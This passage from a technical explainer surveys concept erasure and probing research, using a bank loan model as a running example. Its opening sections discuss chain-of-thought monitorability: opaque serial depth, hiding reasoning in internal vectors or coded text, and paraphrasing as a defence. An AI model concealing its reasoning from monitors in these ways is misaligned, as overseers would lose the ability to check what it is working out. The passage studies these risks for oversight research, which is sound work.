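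| Latent chain of thought | Internal vectors fed back into the network | KL(log T + log D) |
| Persistent opaque memory | Stored internal vectors | No limit set by L, T or D |

If the smallest Gemma model took 1,000 reasoning steps in internal vectors instead of text, its bound would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. The choice between text and vectors therefore affects the bound far more than adding layers does.

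### Which steps count as readable

The measure depends on what counts as a readable point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. A researcher can test whether the contents of a step are enough to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or can consider whether training optimised the step mainly to resemble human writing. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the second idea into a fixed standard. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a step as readable only if it meets these conditions:

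- The model began by learning to imitate material that people can understand, such as text or code, and the step's outputs started out as samples of it.
- The step can output only tokens whose meanings come from that early training, apart from a few with an assigned meaning, such as an end-of-text marker. Internal vectors, blends of several tokens and newly invented tokens all fail this condition.
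- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, for instance as a code for its internal vectors.

Sheffield and colleagues also forbid passing gradients back through a readable step, for a reason similar to the one for training the bank's final layer separately. In a jointly trained bottleneck, the gradient of the task loss changes the encoder so that each decimal helps the final layer, whatever the concept is supposed to mean. A language model normally picks each token by sampling, which blocks that gradient. Reinforcement learning can still reward a whole chain of reasoning for leading to a right answer, but it mostly selects among texts the model would already write. Sheffield and colleagues consider this much less likely to produce meanings that people cannot follow.

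A developer can apply these conditions before training begins, using only the planned architecture and training method. But they don't account for most of what happens afterwards. Text that becomes garbled during reinforcement learning still counts as readable, and so does text that training has pushed to look harmless.

Sheffield and colleagues put the smallest Gemma 3 model's depth at 1,954, but they used a slightly different set of basic operations, so their figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. No open-weight model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000. Depth rose roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights active for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, this implies that depth will double every three to four years.

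Two Chinese models were unusually deep for their number of layers. Kimi-K3 has a form of attention that carries information along the text in an internal state, which Sheffield and colleagues find somewhat concerning. Much of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth comes from a long normalisation routine that handles only 16 numbers at a time. The researchers consider that result a flaw in the measure, since such a routine could not support dangerous reasoning.

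Low depth does not guarantee that a model's reasoning is easy to monitor. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a substantially less monitorable chain of thought than earlier OpenAI models, though the company's chief scientist says the model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think greater depth may have contributed, but the cause is unclear.

### Making the model depend on its text

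Limiting depth restricts what a model can work out without writing, but does not make it use what it writes. An ordinary model can still read the question when it produces its answer, so if one forward pass is enough to solve the problem, the written reasoning may not affect the answer.

A Markovian transformer removes the other path. The model reads the question and writes its reasoning, then has to answer from the reasoning alone. By the data processing inequality, the answer can contain no more information about the question than the reasoning does. In the loan model, this corresponds to deleting z. However, the model could copy the question into its reasoning and solve it silently during the final pass. A strict length limit makes copying harder, but Sheffield and colleagues note that it might also encourage the model to hide information in its words. They are unsure how strong that effect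 would be.

Another design shortens the computation inside the network. In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and colleagues let a model stop at an intermediate layer when the next token is easy to predict, so that the remaining layers can't do unseen work that helps with later tokens. They added exit points to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, and trained it to stop where its prediction already closely matched the final layer's. They tested several settings on 50 school maths problems and had GPT-5 grade the coherence of the answers out of 10.

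The unmodified model scored 8.9. A moderate setting skipped 6.4% of the layers, or about two per token, and scored 7.5. The most aggressive setting skipped 22.4% but scored 1.1, so the text was almost useless. Even that setting does not lower the model's maximum opaque depth, because any token may still use all 28 layers. Karthik and colleagues planned a second stage of training that would reward earlier exits, but had not finished it. They also warn that the model might learn to write filler that looks like reasoning to gain more passes through the network.

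### When the only path has a private meaning

Even if every decision passes through the readable part, the model may use its contents differently from the way people read them. In a hard bottleneck, the final layer learns what "missed a payment" implies from human-labelled answers. A chain of thought has no such labels. Its link to ordinary meaning comes from early training on human writing, and later training can weaken that link. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer can in principle hide a computation undetectably in ordinary-looking text, and expect that enough training towards that goal would succeed.

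Sheffield and colleagues describe a system that would exploit this, which their third condition is meant to exclude. In this system, one network translates a model's internal vectors into blocks of text, and another translates the text back into vectors for the next round of reasoning. Every step passes through text, but if the translation is accurate enough, the system works just like one that passes the vectors along directly.

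Paraphrasing is a partial test for information hidden in the wording of a model's reasoning. A second program rewrites the reasoning in different words with the same meaning, and the model continues from the new version. If its performance falls, it may have been relying on something in the original wording that readers could not see. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that performance could also fall because the new wording is unfamiliar, which a little training on paraphrased text can help rule out. The paraphrasing has to be frequent, because a model could otherwise finish a hidden calculation between paraphrases and then state only the result in plain words. Paraphrasing also would not expose a code based on meaning rather than wording, such as consistently using "good" for "bad", though Sheffield and colleagues think a model is unlikely to stumble on an elaborate code of that kind.

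## Whether an attribute that the adversary cannot find is gone

An adversary can miss a private code in a representation, just as a paraphraser can miss one in a model's text. After adversarial training, the easiest evidence for the bank to get is the adversary's own score. If the adversary does no better than chance at telling men from women, the bank may conclude that the representation no longer contains gender. Researchers have tested that conclusion by training new attackers, and they disagree about how to interpret an attacker's success.

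### The same network, trained again

Elazar and Goldberg ran the most direct version of this test, using tweets. They trained encoders on one of two tasks. In the sentiment task, the encoder predicted whether a tweet had contained happy or sad emojis before they were deleted. In the mention task, it predicted whether the tweet had named another user before the name was deleted. The race labels came with a collection of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. The age and gender labels covered only 436 users, and annotators had worked them out from LinkedIn profiles.

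They balanced the data in every setting, so guessing an attribute was right half the time.

Elazar and Goldberg's encoder was an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word and updates a list of numbers after each word. An adversary with one hidden layer took the final list, the representation, as input, and gradient reversal trained the encoder against that adversary. They then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets. They describe this as the worst case for the attacker, because the adversary had already been applied to exactly these representations.

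On the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy on race fell to around chance early in training and stayed there. It was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, but the attacker reached 56.0% on the same development tweets. The pattern was similar in the other three settings, where the adversary finished within four points of chance.

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, one adversary | Lowest result after strengthening |
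|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 54.8% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | – |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 54.1% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 53.2% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing for race in the sentiment task, but only about a sixth for gender.

Limited capacity cannot explain the gap between adversary and attacker, because the attacker's weights would have worked just as well in the adversary. A more likely explanation is that the adversary had to keep up with an encoder that changed at every step, while the attacker was trained on a fixed one.

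With 10,000 development tweets, chance variation is about one percentage point either way, so the attacker's 56.0% accuracy is clearly above guessing. The signal from any one tweet is weak, but if the attacker's errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets by the same author would be right about 89% of the time. Errors on one person's tweets are probably correlated, which would lower that figure.

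Elazar and Goldberg also checked for overfitting, since the encoder and adversary might have removed the attributes completely from the training tweets but not from other tweets. If so, an attacker trained on 90% of the training tweets and tested on the other 10% should have scored 50%. It scored between 58.1% and 64.3% across the four settings, so the attributes were still readable in the tweets the adversary had trained on.

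Rare words, which they suspected received too few training updates, explain only part of the leakage. To find its source, they swapped components between an encoder trained without an adversary and their least leaky one. Combining the leakier encoder's LSTM with the other's word vectors let an attacker identify race 67.8% of the time. The reverse combination gave 59.3%. Most of the leakage therefore arose in the LSTM, which combines the words, rather than in the vectors for individual words.

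### Strengthening the adversary

No single change to the adversary worked best for every attribute. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. For race, none of the larger adversaries worked better than the original. Among the larger sizes, 8,000 units worked best for gender and 500 for age. Raising λ, the weight on the adversary's loss, reduced leakage for gender and age but not for race. At λ = 5, the sentiment classifier did no better than chance.

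Training against five adversaries at once gave the lowest leakage for race, 54.8%. But the sentiment classifier learned nothing during the first five passes through the data, and with ten adversaries it never learned the task.

Some of the remedies helped the attacker when the data were unbalanced, with one racial group writing most of the positive tweets and the other most of the negative ones. With a single standard adversary, the attacker scored 60.6%. Larger adversaries raised that score to between 63.8% and 69.4%, while five adversaries lowered it to 58.6%. The attacker's own data were balanced, so it could not have scored this well from sentiment alone.

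### The same attacker on other people's writing

A year later, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned what such an attacker has learned. An attacker uses any pattern that improves its accuracy. Some patterns, such as the phrase "as a mother", hold in most contexts. Others hold only for one kind of text, and some arise by chance in a finite sample.

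Barrett and colleagues repeated the mention experiments for age and gender. They tested the attackers on tweets by authors whom they had kept out of training, then on text from other collections. These are the attackers' accuracies on encoders trained with an adversary:

| Test data | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out authors, original Twitter collection | 53.5% | 53.7% |
| 100 newly collected Twitter authors | – | 52.6% |
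| Another labelled Twitter collection | – | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 55.1% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.3% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.2% | 48.3% |

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the leakage did not carry over to other domains, or even to new samples of tweets. Their clearest evidence comes from the encoder trained without an adversary. An attacker could read age from it with 67.9% accuracy on the original collection, but with only 50.3% to 51.0% accuracy on blogs, reviews and other social media. So there may have been little general information about age for the adversary to remove. They also showed 28 people the tweets with the most confident gender predictions, and the people's ratings did not differ significantly between male and female authors.

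Some results fit this conclusion less well. Barrett and colleagues report that the attackers beat chance by a statistically significant margin on held-out authors from the original collection. They report the same for age on blogs, where the attackers scored 55.1%, higher than on the original collection.

These figures are also hard to interpret because the 49,600 tweets came from only 100 newly collected authors. If every tweet were an independent observation, the margin of error would be about 0.4 points and 52.6% would be clear evidence of leakage. But if each author's tweets tended to sway the attacker in the same direction, the sample would behave more like 100 observations, with a margin of about 10 points. Barrett and colleagues do not count this result as different from chance.

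The original age and gender data have the same weakness. The 436 authors wrote about 168,000 tweets, an average of 385 each, so a test set of 10,000 tweets may represent only about 26 people. The race data are less affected because the collection covers 2.8 million users.

### Two kinds of unseen data

Elazar and Goldberg had also tested another 166,000 tweets that were not used to train the encoder, and found more leakage. The attacker identified race 59.7% of the time, up from 56.0%.

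The two findings are compatible. The 59.7% figure is for race, which Barrett and colleagues did not retest. The new tweets also came from the same collection as the old ones, and their race labels were based partly on the words in them, so dialect words that indicated the label in the old tweets would also indicate it in the new ones. Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, changed the source of the text, which also changed the topics, the writers and often how annotators had assigned the labels.

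They also kept the attacker fixed when they moved to new text. This tests whether its rule transfers, but the new representations could still contain the attribute even if the rule fails. Suppose the decimals of the bank's missed-payment score predict gender with 80% accuracy among city applicants and no better than chance among rural ones, while the decimals of the guarantor score do the opposite. An attacker trained on city applicants would score 50% on rural applicants, but a new attacker trained on rural applicants would score 80%. To find out whether the blog representations contained gender, someone would have to train an attacker on blogs.

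Elazar and Goldberg's result is decisive for a claim that an attribute is gone. If an attacker can recover the attribute from new examples of the same population, it is still in the representation, even if the attacker's rule works on no other population. Barrett and colleagues' result limits a different inference, from leakage in one collection of data to a general bias in the model. They call their findings "orthogonal to the main contribution" of the earlier work. To learn whether a leak found in this year's files will matter for next year's applicants, the bank has to test on next year's applicants.

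### Faces, X-rays and gene activity

Adversaries have missed attributes in other kinds of data too. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a network to tell men's faces from women's while hiding race from an adversary. As in the Twitter experiments, their attacker had the same architecture as the adversary. It identified race 53.3% of the time, compared with 62.2% without adversarial training and 42.5% for always guessing the most common group. On these faces, giving the adversary's loss more weight made race easier to recover.

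Song and Shmatikov trained a network to convert the censored representation into one resembling the output of a network trained to recognise race. An attacker using the converted version predicted race correctly 59.4% of the time, which recovered most of the accuracy that adversarial training had appeared to remove. By the data processing inequality, the conversion could only make existing information easier to use, so the earlier attacker had missed some of the information in the censored representation.

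They also showed that a network can encode an attribute that does not vary in its training data. They trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then tested them on faces of four races. Attackers identified race between 60.8% and 62.0% of the time, almost as often as for a network trained on all four. An adversary could not have censored race here, because it needs training examples from different groups. The bank would face this problem with any fact about applicants that did not vary in its old files.

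Adversarial training fell even further short of its aim in more recent work on chest X-rays. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart while hiding the patient's sex. They measured leakage by AUROC, which here is the probability that a probe scores a random man above a random woman. Guessing gives 0.5. The best probes reached about 0.98 without an adversary and still reached about 0.95 with gradient reversal. Parikh and colleagues tried eight adversary strengths and repeated the training five times, and probes could still recover sex.

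Adversarial training did much better in one of their exploratory comparisons, which used several adversaries together. The lowest probe AUROC was 0.521, while the medical task's AUROC was between 0.812 and 0.828 across the settings, compared with 0.840 for an ordinary network. The strongest setting met their standard for removal on the test data but not on the development data. This was a single training run, but the face-recognition results in *TEMPER* were similar, with the best attacker scoring at most 52.5%. Together, these results suggest that adversarial methods can sometimes come close to removing a labelled attribute.

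The comparison also exposed a weakness in methods that add random noise to a representation. Probes given one noisy copy of each representation scored between 0.502 and 0.536, which met the standard. The same representations failed when Parikh and colleagues tested averages or repeated releases. Noise that hides an attribute in one copy tends to cancel out over many, so a bank that recomputed an applicant's representation at every visit could gradually reveal the attribute.

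In the study of mouse age predictors, the adversary's loss rose and then levelled off. Paul and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on the finished representations, and these still recovered sex, tissue type, measuring equipment and source dataset better than probes trained on shuffled labels. Probe accuracy mostly fell as the adversary's weight increased, but not steadily. The adversary was a deeper network than the probe and received five updates in every training step, so its failure to find these attributes, like the failure of the adversary in the Twitter experiments, is hard to explain by a lack of capacity.

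Current language models have a related problem. In the hospital-record experiment by Liu and colleagues, the attacker succeeded by reading the average of the model's internal vectors instead of the single vector the adversary monitored.

### When the test repeats the training measure

An adversary's score is unreliable evidence partly because training has already optimised against it. The same problem can arise without an adversary. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examines two methods for removing gender from word vectors. Both define a word's gender bias as its position along the direction from "she" to "he", and both greatly reduce bias by this measure.

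Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words most strongly associated with either gender in the original vectors. They trained a support vector machine on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest. It identified the original association for 88.9% of the words after one method and 96.5% after the other, compared with more than 98% before the edits. They also sorted the 1,000 most extreme words into two groups by distance alone, without training a classifier. The groups matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words after the first method and 85.6% after the second.

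Gonen and Goldberg's explanation is that the methods moved words relative to "he" and "she" but left most words near their old neighbours. "Nurse" no longer lies closer to "she" than to "he", but it still lies near "receptionist" and "caregiver". Recovery would probably be harder for typical words than for these extreme ones. They expected the adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues to leave similar traces, because it relies on the same definition of bias, but they did not test this.

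Balancing the training data does not ensure removal either. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), Wang, Zhao and colleagues discarded photographs until every labelled activity, such as cooking, showed as many men as women. An attacker then identified gender correctly 54.0% of the time from the true activity labels alone, and 74.8% of the time from the outputs of a model trained on the balanced photographs. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features explain the difference. For example, if children often appear in photographs of cooking, and appear more often with women than with men overall, the model can connect women with cooking through the children.

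That comparison probably overstates the model's contribution. The attacker saw the model's unrounded scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels, and the decimals can carry information about gender just as they can in the bank's reasons. Wang and colleagues did adjust for accuracy before measuring the model's excess leakage, by adding random mistakes to the true labels until these were only as accurate as the model. Adversarial training reduced the excess by 53% to 67%, leaving at least a third of it, and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

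### What would settle the question

To test a claim of removal, the bank should freeze the encoder and train new attackers on everything the final layer receives. It should then test them on people who appear in neither the encoder's nor the attackers' training data, because holding back individual records is not enough if the same person has several. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels can show whether it finds a signal where there is none. For applicants from a new region or year, the bank should test the old attackers and also train new ones, because an old attacker's failure may mean only that the attribute is encoded differently in the new data.

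A test of whether an attribute is gone also needs several kinds of attacker. Parikh and colleagues found that one form of erasure reduced linear probes to near chance, while other probes still reached an AUROC between 0.831 and 0.905. On tabular data, they used logistic regression, decision trees and three neural networks, and reported the highest score. Wang and colleagues point out that even the highest score is a lower bound on leakage, because a better attacker might exist.

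The result also needs a confidence interval, since an accuracy near 50% on a small sample is compatible with considerable leakage. Parikh and colleagues required the upper end of the interval for AUROC to be no higher than 0.55, after widening the intervals to allow for the number of tests. They applied this limit to the final risk scores of models trained with a non-adversarial method, separately for patients with and without each condition. All three training runs passed for fluid in the lungs, with estimates between 0.510 and 0.515 and upper ends between 0.540 and 0.545. All three failed for an enlarged heart, where the estimates were almost the same, at 0.514 to 0.516, but the upper ends were between 0.557 and 0.559. Fewer patients had an enlarged heart, which probably made those estimates less precise.

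Suppose the bank trains five attackers and tests them on 1,000 new applicants, half of them women, and the best attacker is right 50.5% of the time. A 95% interval, widened to allow for five attackers, has a margin of about 4.1 points, so that attacker's true accuracy could be as high as 54.6%. If the best attacker were right equally often on 10,000 applicants, the upper end would fall to 51.8%. The bank could then report that none of its five attackers is likely to identify gender more than 51.8% of the time among similar applicants, which is a narrower claim than saying gender is gone.

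## Whether information that is present is used, and whether erased information returns

An attacker that beats chance shows that the representation z contains information about gender, but the bank's decisions may not depend on it. Scrambling z would show whether the decisions depend on z, but not whether they depend on gender in particular, because scrambling removes everything z contains. To test that, the bank would have to remove only gender from z and see which decisions change.

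### Erasing a property and watching the task

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test and applied it to BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property of a word, such as its part of speech, from BERT's internal vector for that word. They then erased the property by iterative nullspace projection and passed the edited vector to the layer that predicts the word. If the predictions get worse, the model may have relied on the property.

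Almost any edit does some damage, so they ran two checks. One removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. The other adds the true value of the property to the edited vector, as 32 extra numbers, and retrains the prediction layer. If that restores accuracy, the loss of the property accounts for the damage; otherwise, the projection also removed something else.

Before any edit, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because in this version of the test it could see the word it had to predict.

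| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
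| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe identified phrase starts with accuracy far above the 59.3% expected from guessing, yet erasing that property did not reduce task performance. Erasing the detailed part of speech, which the probe identified only slightly better, reduced performance by 82 points, 44 more than erasing random directions did. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the task was only about 0.09.

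Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated, since a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a model can carry a readable property without depending on it. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence either way, because erasing them meant removing 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions did almost as much damage.

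An average can also hide dependence in particular cases. Elazar and colleagues hid the target word from BERT, as is done in its training, and erased the coarse part of speech. Accuracy fell from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns and from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions. A bank that tested only its average decision could likewise miss a dependence on gender among, say, applicants without a guarantor.

The choice of eraser can also change where a model appears to rely on a property. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues cite a finding by Kumar and colleagues that nullspace projection damages useful information unrelated to the property. Belrose's group repeated the part-of-speech test one layer at a time with LEACE, their own eraser, which makes a smaller edit. Nullspace projection had its greatest effect at layer 6 of BERT's 12, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its greatest at layer 11.

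### Later layers can rebuild the property

A test that finds no effect may be misleading for another reason. Linear erasure can leave the property in a nonlinear form, and the next layer may turn it back into a linear one. LEACE changed nothing in the guarantor example, although x₁ and x₂, each 1 or −1, match for every woman and differ for every man. Suppose the next layer contains two ordinary units, each of which outputs a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

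h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ − x₂ − 1).

For a woman at (1, 1), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, and for a woman at (−1, −1), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1. Both are 0 for every man. So h₁ + h₂ is 1 for women and 0 for men, and a linear probe can identify everyone's gender one layer after the eraser. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the eraser didn't remove the information.

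Elazar and colleagues tested whether erased information returns in BERT by erasing the coarse part of speech at one layer and training new probes on the layers above. When the target word was visible, erasing at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 5.7 to 12.7 points, so most of the information had become linearly readable again. Erasing at higher layers lowered accuracy by 16.6 to 46.4 points.

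When the word was hidden, erasing part-of-speech information at the second layer had a lasting effect. Probes on every later layer scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, not far above the 31.8% from always guessing the most common part of speech. When the word was visible, the later layers probably had more to rebuild the information from, because a word largely determines its own part of speech. The researchers also left BERT's special marker tokens unedited, so some information may have survived there.

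### Other components can compensate

A network may also hold the same information in two places, so removing one copy changes little. Researchers who study self-repair delete a component, rather than a property, and measure how the rest of the network responds. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total, from which the last layer computes a score for every possible next word. A component's direct effect is how much its output adds to the correct word's score. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare the direct effect with how far the score falls when they delete the component. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

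In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) deleted whole attention layers, which move information between words, from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. When they deleted middle layers, later components compensated for about 70% of what was lost. Later attention layers contributed more than before, and other late layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word, lowered it less. Earlier researchers had suggested that models acquire this redundancy from dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training, but this model's developers had not used it.

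Rushing and Nanda deleted single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in several families of models reading ordinary text. The repair was partial and varied greatly from one word to the next, sometimes exceeding the original effect. They attribute possibly 30% of it to normalisation, which divides the running total by a measure of its size. Deleting a component usually makes the total smaller, so every remaining contribution counts for more. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after deletion,

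change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, the deleted head had a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Normalisation has offset 0.29 of the expected 0.5 drop, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for a real backup. The experiments examined how the small language model GPT-2 completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives somebody a drink. Three attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. Deleting all three changed the lead of "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Deleting the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual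 effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring one component at a time in the intact network can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore delete the main heads first, then rank the remaining heads by how much the effect of deleting each one has grown. This ranking put a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact network. If part of the bank's network took the larger of two identical numbers, z and z′, engineers who removed either one would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the decision used neither.

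Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. In four language models, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. They then varied the signal in those neurons from full strength (λ = 1) to none (λ = 0) to fully reversed (λ = −1). The contribution of a later unit followed a straight line,

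contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the unit contributes when the main signal is absent. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ that differed reliably from zero, and for 52 of these it was negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights, because they push against the main signal even in the intact model, and deleting the signal merely releases them. *Copy Suppression* had already reported something similar in the task with Mary and John: two heads that suppress the predicted name accounted for *Copy Suppression* (2023)'s figure of 39% of the self-repair.

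The two explanations have different implications for erased information. Suppose a main neuron contributes 3λ to the verdict and a counterweight contributes −2λ, so the total is 1 when λ = 1. Removing the signal takes away a direct effect of 3, but the total falls only by 1, to zero. By Rushing and Nanda's measure, the network has repaired two thirds of the damage, but its output no longer depends on whether the statement is true. In the task with Mary and John, the model still favoured the right name, so information about the name must have reached the output by another route. To find out whether erased information has returned, a researcher therefore has to check whether the output still varies with it.

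### A classifier can reassemble the property

The bank could avoid both problems by erasing gender just before the final layer, where no later component can rebuild it or compensate. Even then, the decision might reveal gender. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied this in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* for log-linear models, which turn weighted sums into probabilities. Logistic regression is the two-class version. They call a representation guarded if such models can extract almost no usable information about the property from it.

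They prove that a yes-or-no decision is safe under one simplification: each model may output only two probabilities, δ on one side of a cut-off and 1 − δ on the other. Let R be the erased representation, Ŷ the decision and S the applicant's gender, and let I_V be the information that such models can use. Then

if I_V(R → S) < ε, then I_V(Ŷ → S) < ε.

If no cut-off on a weighted sum of R can predict gender, gender cannot be predicted from the decision either, because the decision is made by applying such a cut-off. Somebody who knows only the decision can make one guess about gender for "yes" and another for "no", and that guess is a cut-off on the same weighted sum.

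The theorem does not apply to the guarantor example, where the averages were equal but the decision still identified gender 75% of the time. A cut-off on R could already identify gender that often, so R was not guarded in the sense the theorem requires. Equal averages guard R against ordinary log-linear models, which can output any probability, but not against these simplified ones.

With more than two classes, even the proof's central step fails. Suppose the bank offers each applicant whichever of four loan products has the highest score:

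- product A: x₁ + x₂
- product B: −x₁ + x₂
- product C: −x₁ − x₂
- product D: x₁ − x₂

In the guarantor example, women at (1, 1) score 2 for product A and no more than zero for the others, so they get A. Women at (−1, −1) get C, and all men get B or D. Every score is linear and averages zero for both men and women, but the product an applicant gets is enough to identify their gender without error. Picking the highest score is a nonlinear step, and grouping A with C and B with D then separates women from men, which no single cut-off on a weighted sum could do.

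Ravfogel and colleagues prove this more generally. If straight boundaries divide a guarded representation into regions, each containing people of only one gender, some multiclass log-linear model can still recover almost the whole bit of information about gender.

The researchers tested this on short biographies, after erasing gender from BERT's vectors until linear classifiers could predict it at most two points better than always guessing the larger group. For 15 pairs of professions, classifiers trained to tell the two professions apart revealed little about gender. The researchers then trained classifiers with more labels to reveal gender as fully as possible, and four to eight labels were enough to recover it. Those classifiers did not have to predict professions, so the result shows that a multiclass model can reveal erased gender, but not whether a normally trained one would.

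A language model's last layer chooses among many thousands of tokens, so its choice can still reveal a property that was linearly erased just before that layer. This also weakens the result on phrase boundaries in *Amnesic Probing*, because BERT's last layer makes the same kind of choice and could have kept using the boundaries after the projection.

### Erasing at every layer

Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE to the input of every layer in a language model to stop later layers from rebuilding an erased property. They call this procedure concept scrubbing. They have to fit the erasers in layer order because each eraser depends on the averages and covariances at its own layer, and erasing at one layer changes those at all later layers.

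For example, suppose that in the unedited network the averages for men and women at layer two differ by (1, 0), and that the two coordinates are uncorrelated. An eraser fitted there removes the first coordinate and leaves the second. Adding an eraser at layer one might change the difference at layer two to (0.2, 0.3). The old eraser would remove only the first coordinate, leaving a gap of 0.3 in the second. Concept scrubbing therefore fits the eraser for layer one, applies it, runs the edited vectors through to layer two, fits the next eraser on the results, and continues to the last layer.

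Belrose and colleagues used this method to erase part-of-speech information from seven language models. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens and tested on about 4.2 million more. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an earlier linear eraser that does not adjust for correlations between the numbers in a vector.

| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
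|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Scrubbing with LEACE raised the loss by between 1.04 and 2.93 bits, while removing the same number of random directions raised it by at most 0.09. This is strong evidence that the models depend on linearly readable information about parts of speech, or on something closely correlated with it. The losses stayed high, so whatever the layers rebuilt between erasers did not make up for what the erasers removed.

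The size of the effect is less certain. SAL targets the same linear information as LEACE, yet it raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits, so much of that increase must reflect other damage. Some of the increase under LEACE probably does too, because losing part-of-speech information alone should not make a model worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Such a predictor would have a loss of 2.66 on the Pythia models' text, and three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than that.

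### Training on with the eraser in place

All of these experiments edit a frozen network that was trained without an eraser, so the network can get around the eraser only with computations it had already learned. If training continues with the eraser in place, the task loss favours any new encoding that survives the edit and improves predictions. The encoder can get around a fixed eraser by moving the information to another direction. Refitting the eraser at every step would remove the information from the new direction too, but it would miss a code like the one in the guarantor example, which leaves the averages equal. Belrose and colleagues suggest training networks with concept scrubbing and leave open whether the optimiser would get around it with a nonlinear code.

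Few similar experiments have been published. In *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022) inserted a projection meant to reduce gender bias after every layer of BERT, then continued training the whole model. This could reduce bias more than applying the projection to a finished model, but it made the language model less accurate. They measured bias through word associations and how the model interpreted pronouns. These tests don't show whether a new attacker could still recover gender.

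Their projection is also soft: it shrinks directions instead of deleting them. If the bias-related word vectors have a mean square of s along a direction, the default setting multiplies that direction by 1/(1 + s). When s is 9, a tenth of the signal remains, and a later layer can restore it to full size by making its weights ten times as large.

Eid and colleagues also used projection during training and did test with new attackers, but their photographs revealed little about gender to begin with. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) addresses a related problem in image generators. A developer erases a concept from a model's weights and releases the model, and the paper aims to keep the concept erased when other people train the model further.

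Research on safety training provides the clearest evidence that a network can re-encode what an eraser removes. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built on the finding that language models refuse harmful requests largely through one direction in their internal vectors. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to refuse such requests while erasing that direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. After training, they erased either the original direction or a new one computed from the fine-tuned model, and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests.

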